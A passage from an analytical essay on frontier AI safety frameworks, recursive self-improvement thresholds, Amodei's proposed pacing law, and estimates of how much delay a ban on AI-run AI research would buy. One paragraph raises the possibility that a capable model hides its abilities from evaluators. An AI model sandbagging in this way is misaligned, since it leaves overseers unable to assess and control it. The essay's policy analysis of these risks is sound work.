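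Gradual harm mostly falls outside the frameworks. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. That test makes sense for a pandemic or an attack on power grids, but it fits poorly with the slow build-up of harms that Kasirzadeh describes, or with the AI adviser that nobody dares to ignore.

Anthropic comes closest to covering weapons research in general. Its threshold for automated research includes energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research. A model that was very good at designing drones but unremarkable at improving AI could therefore stay below the threshold on the only test Anthropic uses for it. The separate thresholds for chemical and biological weapons cover only part of this gap.

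Many safeguards also apply too late to protect against a company's own staff. Google DeepMind requires measures against misuse before it releases a model that crosses one of its misuse thresholds, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. It believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to deal with insiders for now. Premise 2 includes power held by the people who control an AI, who may be able to use a dangerous model months before the public can. Anthropic's recommendations for when research becomes automated are stricter and cover malicious employees up to and including the chief executive.

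Some critics doubt that companies will enforce their own rules. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises the latest update for adding earlier warning levels, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to follow those on its own. It argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

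Amodei's proposed law would partly address this by letting regulators block training, internal use or release. Diario TI reports that he would limit capability rather than compute, with companies barred from passing levels set by a qualified agency unless safety improved to match. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a related idea, checkpoints at which a company would have to show that a model had specific safety properties before continuing.

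Such checkpoints would apply equally to human-led and AI-run research, which makes them a better complement to the RSI thresholds than a compute cap alone. But Amodei hasn't proposed specific levels, and the checkpoints depend on reliable tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports compulsory tests and audits but worries that a company could comply with the law without revealing much. A capable model might also hide its abilities from the evaluators. If OpenAI suspects this, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability, but that estimate may be hard to make when the model is more capable than its evaluators.

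### What would a ban on AI-run research buy?

Suppose governments went further and banned AI from doing AI research, while people continued as before. The slowdown scenario gives a rough idea of the effect. People alone would need a little over four years to gain 30 ECI points, which is about what the frontier gained between June 2024 and June 2026. The time a ban would buy depends on how much AI would otherwise have helped:

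| Gain in research effort per ECI point | Time to gain 30 points with AI's help | Extra time from a complete ban |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4 years | 10 months |
| 9% | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 12% | 11 months | 3.3 years |

These figures are approximate because they use the eventual rates of progress and ignore the transition. Above 15%, progress with AI's help would keep accelerating, so a ban would prevent an explosion as well as buy time. The ban therefore helps most in the cases that people worried about RSI consider most dangerous.

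The ban helps much less if a dangerous ability is already close. With AI's help at 9%, a gain of 4 points would take about three months. Without any help, it would take seven, so the ban would delay that gain by four months. If a hacking system needs only a small improvement to become catastrophic, securing computers would be a better use of effort than arguing about who may do the research.

A realistic ban would also be incomplete, because few companies would agree to give up coding agents. Amodei distinguishes using AI as an aid from full RSI, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. If a ban on autonomous research reduced AI's help from 9% per point to 3%, people would gain 30 points in 3.4 years instead of 1.8, which is still a delay of about 20 months. But inspectors would have to decide whether the people at a company were choosing the experiments or only approving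 a list that an AI had written.

The value of the extra time depends on what people do with it. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions better security around biological laboratories and progress in alignment as possible uses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise argues that companies should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up, and that progress would still seem fast. Amodei would exempt safety research from the waiting period. A similar exemption from a ban would let AI help with this work, but it would also create a loophole, since a method that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too.

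Companies might respond to a ban by hiring more people and buying more chips, which would move the slowdown scenario closer to the boom. At 17 points a year, human researchers would gain the same 30 points in less than two years. To preserve the delay, a government would also have to limit the growth of training compute or stop development at set levels of capability.

Human-led progress would also make the ban more dangerous to break. After four years, companies would have better models and far more chips than when the ban began. The first company to break the ban, or to resume after it ended, could immediately use a much more capable AI for research.
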